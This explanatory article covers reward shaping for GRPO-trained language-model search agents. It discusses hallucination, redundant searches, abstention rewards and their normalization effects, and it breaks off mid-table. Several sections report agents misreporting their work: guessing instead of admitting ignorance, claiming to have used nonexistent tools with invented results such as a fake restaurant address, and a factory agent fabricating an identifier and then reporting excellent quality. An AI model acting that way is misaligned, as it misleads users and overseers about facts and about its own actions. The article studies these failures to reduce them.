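# Reward shaping against hallucination and redundant tool calls in reinforcement learning of language-model agents

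## What is being trained, and what counts as a hallucination or a wasted tool call?

A language-model agent is a large language model with tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, that it can call while working on a task. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule assigns each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The simplest rule, called an outcome reward, gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. It takes little computation, but it doesn't reward admitting ignorance or penalize tool calls, and agents trained with it tend to guess and to overuse their tools.

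Reward shaping means adding to or changing that reward to influence how an agent does a task as well as whether it succeeds. The term also has an older, stricter sense in reinforcement-learning theory, where the additions provably leave the best policy (the best way of choosing what to do next) unchanged. Work on language-model agents uses the term loosely, without that guarantee, and often intends to change the best policy.

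### One rollout from start to finish

A rollout, or trajectory, is one complete attempt at a question. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the model is asked for the city and state where the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. The reference answer is McComb, Mississippi. The model first reasons that it has to find out who the singer is, then writes a search query between two tags. At the closing tag, the surrounding program halts the model, sends the query to a search engine and pastes the top passages into the text. One of them names Britney Spears. The model resumes with all the earlier text still in its context, searches for her birthplace and gets a passage that gives McComb, Mississippi.

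The model now has the answer, but it runs a third search anyway, on where McComb is, and gets back an article on a city in Pike County, Mississippi. It then reasons that it only had to confirm the state, "which I already know from the previous search". It writes the answer between answer tags, which ends the rollout. A rollout also ends when the model has used all four actions this system allows. For comparison, Jin and colleagues gave the same question to a model trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine. That model decided that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

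### How GRPO learns from a group of rollouts

*Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) calls Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) the predominant algorithm in recent work on training agents. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematics model from the company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward, and compares the actual reward with that prediction. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained. GRPO has no value model, which reduces the sets of weights in memory from three to two, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

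In place of a prediction, GRPO uses the other attempts at the same question. It samples a group of *G* rollouts, scores each one, and turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Training makes a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction has a stronger effect. The advantage of a correct answer depends on the rest of the group. If one rollout in four is correct, it gets an advantage of about +1.73; if three in four are correct, each gets about +0.58. If all four earn the same reward, the numerator is zero for each of them and the model learns nothing from the question in that step. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample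 Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes, which avoids a division by zero in this case. The group size is 64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in the experiments of Chen and colleagues, and 5 in Search-R1.

Training then maximises an objective built from the advantages. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the algorithm divides the token's probability under the current model by its probability under the model that produced the rollout, and multiplies this ratio by the advantage. It repeats the multiplication with the ratio clipped to a narrow band around 1, and uses the smaller of the two products. Search-R1 sets the band at 0.8 to 1.2. Once a token from a good rollout has become 20% more likely than it was, making it likelier still does not raise the objective, and neither does further lowering the probability of a token from a bad rollout once it has become 20% less likely. This keeps a few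 lucky or unlucky rollouts from changing the model much in one update.

The full objective also includes a penalty called the KL term, which grows as the model's output probabilities drift from those of a fixed reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The term's weight is 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in Search-R1. Chen and colleagues set the weight to zero to let the model explore more freely, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits the term.

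When a model uses search, part of the text in a rollout comes from the search engine, and the model should get neither credit nor blame for that text. Search-R1 therefore masks the tool output so that only the model's own tokens count in the objective. When Jin and colleagues removed the mask, average accuracy over seven test sets fell from 0.431 to 0.343 for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 0.303 to 0.262 for one with 3 billion. They ran that comparison with PPO, but the reasoning behind the mask also applies to GRPO.

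All the remaining tokens of a rollout share one advantage. In the Curious rollout, the search that found the birthplace therefore gets the same reinforcement as the search that only confirmed it. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that scores each reasoning step, so that a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later ones. This variant needs a way to score single steps, which an outcome reward doesn't provide.

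### Four rollouts of one question

Suppose a group for the Curious question contains the four rollouts below. B is the record from Search-R1, and C repeats the guess made by the model that had no search engine. A and D are invented to complete the group.

| Rollout | What happens | Calls | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Recalls that Curious is Britney Spears's perfume, searches for her birthplace, answers correctly | 1 | 1 | +1 |
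| B | Searches for the perfume, the birthplace and the town, answers correctly | 3 | 1 | +1 |
| C | Guesses "Houston" without searching | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| D | Searches once, finds nothing useful, says that it does not know | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, which gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. (Software that divides by *G* − 1 when it computes the standard deviation gives ±0.87 instead. The pattern is the same.)

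Training therefore does not favor A over B, although B uses three times as many searches. It also does not favor D over C, which is more troubling because C gives the user false information and D does not. Length still makes a small difference. GRPO in its original form averages the loss over the tokens of each rollout, so each token in a long rollout gets a slightly smaller update than each token in a short one. But a wordy rollout with a single search would be affected in the same way.

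### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Tests with short answers use a narrower working definition, which counts a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model could have abstained, for example by saying "I don't know". Rollout C's answer is a hallucination under both definitions. A rollout that answered only "McComb" would be harder to classify. The answer is true, but a strict comparison with "McComb, Mississippi" would mark it wrong, so a count of wrong answers would include a true statement.

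The line between answering and abstaining is also unclear. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, define abstention as deliberately withholding a direct answer. This covers both a bare "I don't know" and a reply that gives partial information without committing to an answer.

Searching can also cause the error it is meant to prevent. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the answer depended on when Arline Burks Gant died. The search engine returned passages about a Barbara Stoddard Burks, the model's reasoning raised the possibility that the two were the same person, and its answer was wrong. The same model answered correctly in a rollout without search.

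*ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset for detecting hallucinations that occur after a tool call, instead checks whether the answer is faithful to what the tool returned. An answer fails if it contradicts the tool's response, leaves out something the question required, or offers an action that no available tool can perform. It also fails if it adds background information that the tool didn't return, so even an accurate statement from the model's memory could count as a hallucination under this standard.

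*Tool hallucination* is a separate problem in which an agent calls a tool that does not exist or does not fit the task, or invents the tool's arguments or results. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tests for it by, for instance, asking for the current time in a named place while giving the agent no tools. An agent fails if it invents a clock function and its output. Invented arguments are harder to notice. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory agent that had to look up quality problems at a bonding station. The agent invented a plausible identifier for the station, the query returned zero rows, and the agent reported that quality there was excellent. In a controlled test with 72 tool calls of this type, the model fabricated 43% of the identifiers.

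An agent can make such errors and still solve its task. *StateMirror* (2026) found at least one hallucinated tool call in 43.9% of 4,398 coding-agent rollouts, and in 32.3% of the rollouts that solved their task.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, count a repeated call with identical inputs and outputs as a tool hallucination, an error of timing. Such a call invents nothing, so it fits better under redundant calls. When none of the available tools suits the request, *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) counts every call as a hallucination and abstention as the correct response. An agent whose only tool is a search box that accepts any text has little opportunity to choose a wrong tool or write a malformed argument, so most of the search experiments provide evidence about false answers and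 wasted calls but little about tool hallucination.

### What counts as a wasted call

A *redundant tool call* is one without which the model would still have reached the correct answer. A single rollout rarely shows whether a call was redundant, because it doesn't show what the model would have answered without the call. Chen and colleagues give the example of a question about which African hip hop group made the album *Donker Mag*. The model writes that it is "not immediately familiar" with the album and searches for it. With search switched off, the same model correctly names Die Antwoord, so the call was redundant, though nothing in the model's reasoning indicated this. On another question, about who runs the hedge fund Baupost, the search was necessary, because the model wrongly answers Warren Buffett without it and reaches the correct answer, Seth Klarman, after a single search.

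In *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) assume that each pair of question and model has a smallest sufficient number of calls. This number isn't known in advance, so they estimate it as the fewest calls in any correct rollout seen so far. In the example group that is one call, so two of B's three calls count as surplus. But B's record supports this only for the third call. The first search is necessary if the model cannot recall whose perfume Curious is, and A managed without it because the model happened to remember in that attempt.

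The third call was redundant by the definition because it confirmed information the model already had, but Jin and colleagues describe it approvingly as self-verification. If the second search had returned the wrong Britney, the same check might have caught the mistake and would then have been necessary. A habit of checking produces many redundant calls and a few valuable ones, and no one can tell beforehand which calls will be valuable. This is a good reason to adopt the rule in *Toward Efficient Agents*, a survey by Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), that an agent counts as efficient only if the quality of its work stays acceptable.

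What counts as a hallucination or a wasted tool call depends on the *knowledge boundary*, which separates questions a model can answer from its own parameters from those that need outside information. Chen and colleagues place a question inside the boundary if at least one of eight rollouts without tools gets it right. This test is lenient. Of the questions that passed it early in training, 18.1% had exactly one correct rollout, and some of those may have been lucky guesses. A threshold of four in eight would put fewer questions inside the boundary. The boundary also moves as training changes the model.

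*Over-search* and *under-search* are failures to respect this boundary. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define both for individual steps in *Search Wisely*. Over-search is a search step whose answer the model could have derived from its memory and the earlier steps. Under-search is a non-search step that yields a wrong answer. To measure over-search, they stop the rollout just before each query, have the model answer from its own knowledge, and use a second language model to judge whether this answer is equivalent to the one the first model gave after searching. To measure under-search, they compare the answer at each non-search step with a stronger model's answer.

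Both measures misclassify some steps. The first checks only whether two answers match, not whether either is correct, so it counts a step as over-search when the model gives the same wrong answer with and without the search. The second counts every wrong step without a search, including those where the model had all the facts but reasoned badly, so no search would have helped.

Xie and colleagues use "over-search" more broadly, to include searching on a question that has no answer, such as who will be president of the United States in 2075. They judge over-searching across a whole set of questions rather than in single cases, because a model can be right for the wrong reasons or flip between right and wrong as noisy passages come in. By their definition, a model is over-searching when extra searches keep using resources but hardly raise the share of correct responses.

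### Changing the reward and changing the advantage

A designer can break the ties in the example by changing the rewards before GRPO compares the rollouts, or by changing the advantages afterwards. Both methods produce a new set of advantages, but they behave differently.

Deducting 0.1 from B's reward for its extra searches changes the rewards to 1, 0.9, 0 and 0, lowers the mean to 0.475, and gives advantages of about +1.10, +0.89, −1.00 and −1.00. B's advantage falls and A's rises, although A's reward is unchanged. Deducting the 0.1 from B's advantage instead gives +1, +0.9, −1 and −1, so only B's advantage changes.

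A change to the reward is thus normalized by the group's mean and standard deviation, so its final effect depends on the other rollouts. Normalization also removes the absolute scale of the rewards, so a reward of 10 for a correct answer gives the same four advantages as a reward of 1. A change to the advantage keeps the size that the designer gave it. It can also differ from token to token, raising the advantage of one search in a rollout and lowering that of another, which a single reward for the whole rollout does not allow. However, the designer has to choose the scale by hand.

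### The usual test bed

Most of the search experiments in this field copy the Search-R1 set-up or stay close to it. The tool is a search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. For each query, a retrieval model called E5 returns the three best-matching passages. The agents are small open models, mostly from the Qwen family, with 3 to 14 billion parameters in the original experiments. Training combines Natural Questions, a set of real user queries, with HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article.

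The tests cover seven benchmarks. Most questions in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA need a single lookup. Those in HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle need several, and MuSiQue questions take two to four reasoning steps. Training uses only two of the seven benchmarks, so the other five test whether the learned behaviour carries over to unseen datasets.

The reward is exact match (EM), which is 1 if the answer is identical to the reference after normalising details such as capitals and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the average EM over a test set. An abstention always scores 0. With this reward, PPO brought the 7-billion-parameter base model to an average EM of 0.431, compared with 0.304 for a version that retrieved passages once and then answered, and 0.276 for reinforcement learning without search. GRPO learned faster than PPO, but its reward collapsed in long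 runs, and it finished at 0.350 for this model. For the instruction-tuned model of the same size, GRPO scored slightly higher than PPO, at 0.396 compared with 0.385.

Papers on economical tool use report two more figures, the mean number of calls per question and *tool productivity*, which Wang and colleagues introduced:

$$\text{tool productivity} = \frac{\text{number of correct answers}}{\text{total number of tool calls}}$$

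If the four rollouts were the answers to four test questions, EM would be 0.5, the mean number of calls 1.25, and tool productivity 2/5, or 0.4. C's wrong guess does not lower tool productivity, since it used no calls, but D's honest search does. Xie and colleagues propose a broader measure, Tokens Per Correctness, which divides a weighted token count, summed over all questions, by the number of correct responses. The count for each question is the number of tokens the model writes, plus a quarter of the tokens it reads, plus 500 for each search. An abstention counts as correct if the question has no answer.

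Comparisons are safest within a single paper, because units and baselines differ between papers. Chen and colleagues report tool productivity per hundred calls, so their 14.33 corresponds to 0.143 in the units of Wang and colleagues. Baselines can differ even when they share a name. In the reproduction by Wang and colleagues, Search-R1 with GRPO and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model makes about 1.7 calls per question on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. Chen and colleagues, who allow six calls and sample larger groups, report 1.05 for a model of the same family and size on the same three sets. A method reported to save a third of the calls therefore has many more calls to save against the first baseline than against the second.

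## Why does rewarding only correct answers lead to guessing and unnecessary calls?

In the example group, an outcome reward gives one search the same score as three, and a wrong guess the same score as "I don't know". These ties explain why training with that reward doesn't remove needless calls and guesses, but either would become more common only if it sometimes earned a higher reward.

### How many searches agents could skip

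Wu and colleagues measured over-search and under-search in Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, two search agents trained with reinforcement learning. Both use a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and were tested on questions from four multi-hop benchmarks. Search-R1 could have answered from memory in 27.7% of its search steps, and R1-Searcher in 20.2%. Yet 33.98% of Search-R1's steps without a search were wrong, as were 63% of R1-Searcher's. Both agents therefore made unnecessary searches and also skipped searches they needed. R1-Searcher did worst on questions where it never searched, with over 72% of its steps wrong.

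Other language models judged these steps, so the rates are rough. A cruder check compares the number of searches with the number of reasoning steps that the benchmark lists for each question. Search-R1 searched more often than that on 51.2% of MuSiQue questions and 40.8% of Bamboogle questions, while R1-Searcher did so on only 10.6% and 6.4%. On MuSiQue, Search-R1 was right on 31% of the questions where the two numbers matched, but on only 17% of those where it searched more. The extra searches may not have caused the errors, since an agent will also search again when a question is hard or the first passages are useless.

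### How calls grow during training

These figures describe finished agents, so they can't show what training changed. Chen and colleagues followed Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, through GRPO training. They grouped the multi-hop questions it answered correctly at step 20 by whether it had made zero, one or two calls, then looked at the same questions again at step 240. The number of calls had risen substantially in all three groups. Some answers were still correct but took extra calls. Others had become wrong, which Chen and colleagues attribute to noisy search results.

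This design exaggerates the trend. Questions that start out correct can't improve, and questions that start with zero calls can't use fewer, so random variation alone would make the selected questions look worse later. Counts over whole training batches avoid this problem and show a smaller rise, from about 320 search calls per batch to over 370 by step 300. The average response grew from about 2,300 tokens to over 2,500.

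In the same experiments, however, Qwen3-4B made fewer calls after GRPO than with prompting alone, although calls increased during training. Without reinforcement learning, it made 3.43 calls per multi-hop question and 2.27 per single-hop question. After GRPO, it made 3.16 and 1.41.

### Why a useless call survives

Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, work out what an outcome reward does to tool use in an idealized model of training on a single question. Each rollout's probability grows in proportion to its reward minus the average reward. Let $u$ be the share of rollouts that call a tool, $p_{\text{tool}}$ the accuracy of those rollouts, and $p_{\text{free}}$ the accuracy of the rest. Summing the growth over all tool-using rollouts gives

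$$\frac{du}{dt} = u\,(p_{\text{tool}} - \bar p), \qquad \bar p = u\,p_{\text{tool}} + (1-u)\,p_{\text{free}}$$

and substituting the average $\bar p$ into the first equation gives

$$\frac{du}{dt} = u(1-u)(p_{\text{tool}} - p_{\text{free}})$$

Tool use grows only if rollouts with tools succeed more often than rollouts without them. In the example group, two of the three rollouts that search are correct and the one that doesn't search is wrong, so training favors searching. If the model does equally well either way, the right-hand side is zero and training doesn't push tool use up or down. The same algebra applies when comparing rollouts with one search to rollouts with three.

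Under this equation, a needless call therefore does not reduce the reward. Why such calls become more frequent during training is an empirical question. A likely reason is that the same network handles every question. Searching helps on many of them, so training reinforces it, and the model also begins to search more on questions where it brings no benefit. The equation leaves out this effect because it treats each question separately.

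In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced such a spread. They used GRPO to train an agent with a search engine and a Python interpreter on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, rewarding only the final answer. In one run, they put a meaningless tag that looked like a web-index label before every factual question. After training, they added the tag to grade-school problems from the GSM8K benchmark, which need no search. The agent searched on 40.1% of the problems with the tag and on 0.9% of the same problems without it. An agent that had never seen the tag in training searched on 1.5% with the tag and 0.1% without it.

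Accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so a reward for correct answers would hardly have discouraged these searches. The effect appeared only for search. Tags that suggested Python code were attached to mathematics problems in training, but they did not notably increase Python calls on factual questions. During training, the agent had become much better at factual questions but hardly better at mathematics, which suggests that it carries a tool habit over to other questions only once the tool has started to improve its results.

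The experiment shows that outcome-only training can tie a tool to an irrelevant feature of the question. But the setting is artificial, because no mathematics problem in training carried the tag, so the agent never had a chance to unlearn the association. The same process may cause the growth that Chen and colleagues measured, but this is still an inference. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026), an audit of agents that use image tools, also hypothesizes that outcome-only rewards lead to redundant calls.

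### Why a guess beats an abstention

A guess that is right with probability $p$ gets an average reward of $p$, while abstaining gets 0, so guessing is better whenever it has any chance of being right.

Suppose two rollouts in a group of four guess, two abstain, and one of the guesses happens to be correct. The correct guess gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three rollouts get −0.58 each. The two guesses average +0.58, so training makes guessing more likely and abstaining less likely. If both guesses are wrong, all four rewards are zero and the question has no effect on training, so no group can make abstaining more likely.

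This also follows from arithmetic, and training runs support it. *KARL* (2026) reports that rewarding only correct answers suppressed abstention entirely, and *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) identifies the same gap in the reward for search agents.

### Inventing tools that do not exist

An agent can also guess about its tools. *The Reasoning Trap* measures this with the SimpleToolHalluBench benchmark, which contains two requests for each of 296 tools. One names the tool and tells the agent to use it, but the agent has no tools. The other describes a task that requires the tool, but the agent has only an irrelevant one. In both cases the agent should say that it lacks the right tool. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, judges the responses and counts a direct answer as a hallucination too, because human reviewers had removed requests that a model could answer from its own knowledge.

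When asked to find a restaurant's address with a named tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct claimed to have used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

The table gives the percentage of hallucinated responses before and after each change that strengthens reasoning. Distillation here means training a smaller model on text written by a stronger reasoning model.

| Model | Change | No tool | Irrelevant tool |
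|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning on tool tasks | 34.8 → 90.2 | 54.7 → 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 34.8 → 74.3 | 54.7 → 78.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 62.5 → 96.3 | 99.7 → 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | Thinking mode off → on | 4.1 → 5.4 | 36.2 → 56.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Thinking mode off → on | 5.1 → 8.8 | 46.6 → 50.7 |
| DeepSeek, 671B | V3 → R1 | 10.8 → 17.6 | 33.8 → 42.6 |
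| Kimi-K2, 1T | Instruct → Thinking version | 1.0 → 4.4 | 15.5 → 21.3 |

Some of the differences are small. The rise from 4.1% to 5.4%, for example, is four more responses out of 296. But every comparison goes in the same direction, including those between very large models. Both rates also rose after training with GRPO on GSM8K mathematics problems alone, so the effect doesn't require practice with tools.

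A further experiment tried to separate the effects of reasoning and reinforcement learning by training Qwen2.5-7B twice on the same tool tasks with the same reward, once with a written reasoning step before each call and once without. Hallucination in the no-tool test rose from 34.8% to 41.4% without the step and to 90.2% with it. *The Reasoning Trap* concludes that reasoning matters more than reinforcement learning as such. However, the score on the training tasks also rose more with reasoning, from 0.22 to 0.45, compared with 0.28 without it, so part of the gap in hallucination may come from more successful training. A general decline in following instructions is a less likely explanation, because scores on two tests of that ability fell by less than 3 points.

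The evidence from the model's internal activations is weaker. After the mathematics training, its activations on mathematics problems stayed close to those of the original model, with a similarity above 0.9 (1 means identical), while on tool requests the similarity fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers. But after training on tool tasks, which produced the 90.2% rate, activations on the two kinds of input shifted by similar amounts. Neither comparison shows that the shifts cause hallucination.

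None of these experiments changed the reward, so they can't show that rewarding only correct answers causes the problem. Every training task in the tool runs could be solved with the tools provided, so a model could never earn a reward by admitting that a tool was missing. This is a plausible cause, and *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) also connects the finding to a lack of abstention. But the training tasks can't be the only cause, because turning on the thinking mode raises the rate without further training.

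The problem was also hard to fix. An explicit instruction to use only the tools provided lowered the no-tool rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, lowered it to 55.8%, but the score on tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

### When tools go unused

The equation from *PRIOR* also implies that tool use should shrink if rollouts with tools do worse than those without, even where a well-made call would have helped.

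In *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026) studied this in models that work with images and text and can run Python, search the web or zoom in on a picture. Under GRPO, only about 20–35% of rollouts used a tool, and the share stayed near 30% throughout training. On about 40% of the questions where the model tried a tool, every rollout that used one was wrong. For rollouts without tools, the figure was about 25%.

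Suppose two of eight rollouts use a tool and fail, while three of the other six are correct. The mean reward is 0.375, and both tool-using rollouts get an advantage of −0.77. Training then discourages their calls, including any that were sensible. If the other six fail as well, all the advantages are zero. Either way, training doesn't encourage tool use on that question.

The gap between 40% and 25% partly reflects group size. At the same 50% accuracy, two rollouts are both wrong a quarter of the time, but six are all wrong less than 2% of the time. An intervention by Kang and colleagues gives better evidence that the model was missing useful calls. When all the tool-using rollouts for a question failed, they kept the reasoning before a call and resampled the call and everything after it. Tool use rose by 28 percentage points over training, and the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 62.3%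 on nine benchmarks, compared with 60.5% under GRPO. On four of the benchmarks, a bonus for tool use instead lowered the average from 51.9% to 50.8%, and a penalty lowered it to 46.0%.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) measures directly how calls share the blame for a failed rollout. It uses a version of GRPO in which each rollout counts once for every turn the model takes, so longer rollouts weigh more in the group's mean and standard deviation. Adding up the advantages of all the tokens that form tool calls in a group gives

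$$\text{total tool credit} = M\sigma\,(\bar m^{+} - \bar m^{-})$$

where $M$ is the number of turns in the group, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $\bar m^{+}$ and $\bar m^{-}$ are the average numbers of tool-call tokens per turn in correct and incorrect rollouts. The total is negative whenever the incorrect rollouts contain more tool-call tokens per turn, even if most rollouts are correct. Take two correct rollouts with two turns and 20 tool-call tokens each, and one incorrect rollout with four turns and 80. The advantages are +1, +1 and −1, and the total is 20 + 20 − 80 = −40.

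In training runs on mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, the total was negative in most batches. Two further effects made it worse. Because the training objective weighted every token equally, long incorrect rollouts counted for more than short correct ones, and this alone turned the total from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches. Models also tended to retry failed tool calls, and if the final answer was wrong, even a successful retry received part of the penalty.

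These measurements establish that outcome rewards penalize working calls, but it is less certain that these penalties caused the model's decline. Over the same run, fewer calls executed successfully and accuracy fell below that of a model without tools, but the share of rollouts using tools stayed fairly stable. A remedy that stops the average advantage of tool-call tokens from going negative raised accuracy by 4.61 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.61 points for a 3-billion-parameter one. It also trains the model on its earlier successful calls, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of penalizing working calls.

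An agent can also nearly stop using a tool during training while its accuracy rises. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) trained an agent with a zoom tool on questions about spatial relations in pictures. The share of rollouts using the tool fell from about 20% to about 2% within 80 steps, while accuracy rose to 59.2%. An agent that never had the tool reached 58.1%. They suspect that training favors the shorter path of answering directly, but they don't claim to have established the cause.

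Whether a model trained with an outcome reward ends up using tools often or rarely can depend on where training starts. Before reinforcement learning, Hu and colleagues taught three copies of one image-and-text model to use tools. The first copy learned from examples with one call, the second from examples with two or three, and the third from examples with at least four. All three then went through the same GRPO training with the same outcome reward. Their final accuracy was similar, at 67.7%, 67.7% and 66.2%, but the first copy used tools on 75% of the test questions, the second on 21% and the third on 5%.

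Tools had lowered accuracy by 15 and 20 points in the two copies that learned from longer examples, and those copies largely stopped using tools, as the equation predicts. In the remaining copy, tools had made almost no difference, and the share of questions on which it used them rose from 68% to 75%. After training, that copy scored only 0.02 points higher with tools than without them, though the calls may have helped on some questions and hurt on others.

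## How can the reward make "I don't know" better than a wrong guess?

An outcome reward encourages guessing because it scores a wrong answer no lower than an abstention. The simplest remedy is a three-valued reward, which gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. A guess with probability $p$ of being right then earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average, which is less than the 0 for "I don't know" when $p$ is below one half.

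A designer who wants more caution can raise the penalty for an error from 1 to some larger number $k$. Answering then pays if

$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With $k = 3$, the model should answer only if it is at least 75% likely to be right, and with $k = 9$, only if it is at least 90% likely. Rewarding abstentions can produce the same result. If the three rewards are $r_c$ for correct, $r_a$ for abstaining and $r_w$ for wrong, the threshold is $(r_a - r_w)/(r_c - r_w)$, so only the position of $r_a$ relative to $r_w$ and $r_c$ matters. This threshold describes the best policy under the reward, but training with GRPO often does not find that policy.

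### The argument about grading

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for this kind of scoring in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They argue that training on text alone makes some such errors unavoidable. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they would expect the model to invent at least a fifth of the birthdays it is asked for.

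Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests score responses the way an outcome reward does, and Kalai and colleagues prove that this scoring favors guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way and gave no credit for "I don't know". Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than "I don't know" when the search finds nothing.

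Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question state a confidence target $t$ and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for errors, which is the formula above solved for $k$. (One of their examples pairs a target of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) They did not train a model with this penalty. Their proof also does not show how much of any real model's hallucination comes from right-or-wrong grading.

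### What happens inside a group

If a group of $G$ rollouts contains $n_c$ correct and $n_w$ wrong answers, the mean of the three-valued rewards is $(n_c - n_w)/G$, as Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, point out. An abstention has a reward of 0, so its advantage is

$$A_{\text{abstain}} = \frac{n_w - n_c}{G\,\sigma}$$

Training therefore makes abstaining more likely only when the group has more wrong answers than correct ones. With a penalty of $k$ for each wrong answer, the numerator becomes $k\,n_w - n_c$. The table shows the effect on the four rollouts of the Curious question.

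| Rollout | Outcome reward | Three-valued, $k=1$ | Three-valued, $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct, one search | +1.00 | +0.90 | +0.76 |
| B, correct, three searches | +1.00 | +0.90 | +0.76 |
| C, wrong guess | −1.00 | −1.51 | −1.68 |
| D, "I don't know" | −1.00 | −0.30 | +0.15 |

C and D are no longer tied. With $k = 1$, training still makes D less likely, which is reasonable because two of the three rollouts that gave an answer got it right. A and B remain tied because the new reward does not depend on tool calls.

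Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *TruthRL*, the main study of this reward, that it penalizes abstention in "groups including abstention and at least one correct response". This is too broad, because in a group with one correct answer, two wrong ones and one abstention, the mean reward is −0.25 and the abstention gets an advantage of +0.30. They did find that abstentions became rarer over training in groups with a correct answer, but they measured this across all such groups together, and the result would be the same if correct answers merely outnumbered wrong ones in most of them.

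Normalization causes a more serious problem when $k$ is not 1. If a group contains only two kinds of outcome, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the distance between their rewards. For example, if three of four rollouts abstain and one answers wrongly, the wrong answer's normalized reward is −1.73 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. He, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that such groups are rare and become rarer during training.

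Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, work out the consequence for a model that nearly always abstains. A group then contains at most one answer, whose advantage is $+\sqrt{G-1}$ or $-\sqrt{G-1}$, so training favors answering whenever $p$ is above one half, regardless of $k$. A designer who sets $k = 4.5$ wants answers only when $p$ is above 0.82, but for such a model GRPO also encourages answers when $p$ is between 0.50 and 0.82.

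He and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation but still subtracted the mean. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a different confidence target in each prompt, as Kalai and colleagues had suggested for tests. Without the division, the penalties for high targets became so large that they dominated training, so the researchers gradually shrank all the rewards for those targets. Shrinking a question's three rewards by the same factor does not change its threshold.

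As the target accuracy rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate over eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. Raising the target therefore made the model abstain more and answer more accurately, but it didn't guarantee the target accuracy, since 81% is well short of 90%. When He and colleagues reproduced an earlier method that used ordinary GRPO, they found almost no difference between targets.

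### What TruthRL achieved

Wei and colleagues used the plain version, with $k = 1$. They trained on questions from CRAG, a benchmark that supplies up to 50 web pages with each question, and tested on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. In the retrieval setting, the model receives the passages with the question and does not decide when to search, so this tests answering and abstaining more than agent behavior. A larger model, Llama3.3-70B, judged whether answers were correct.

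Two of the baselines, R-Tuning and RFT, first look for questions the model cannot answer. They sample 256 responses to each training question, and if none is correct, they make "I don't know" the target response. R-Tuning then fine-tunes the model on these targets, while RFT fine-tunes it on its own reasoning that ends in the target response. SFT is ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and RLKF is a version of it that teaches the model to refuse questions it doesn't know the answer to. Training with the binary reward is the same as TruthRL, except that abstentions have no separate reward value.

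The table gives the percentage of wrong answers, then of correct answers, averaged over the four benchmarks. Most of the remaining responses are abstentions.

| Method | Llama3.1-8B, retrieval | Llama3.1-8B, none | Qwen2.5-7B, retrieval | Qwen2.5-7B, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
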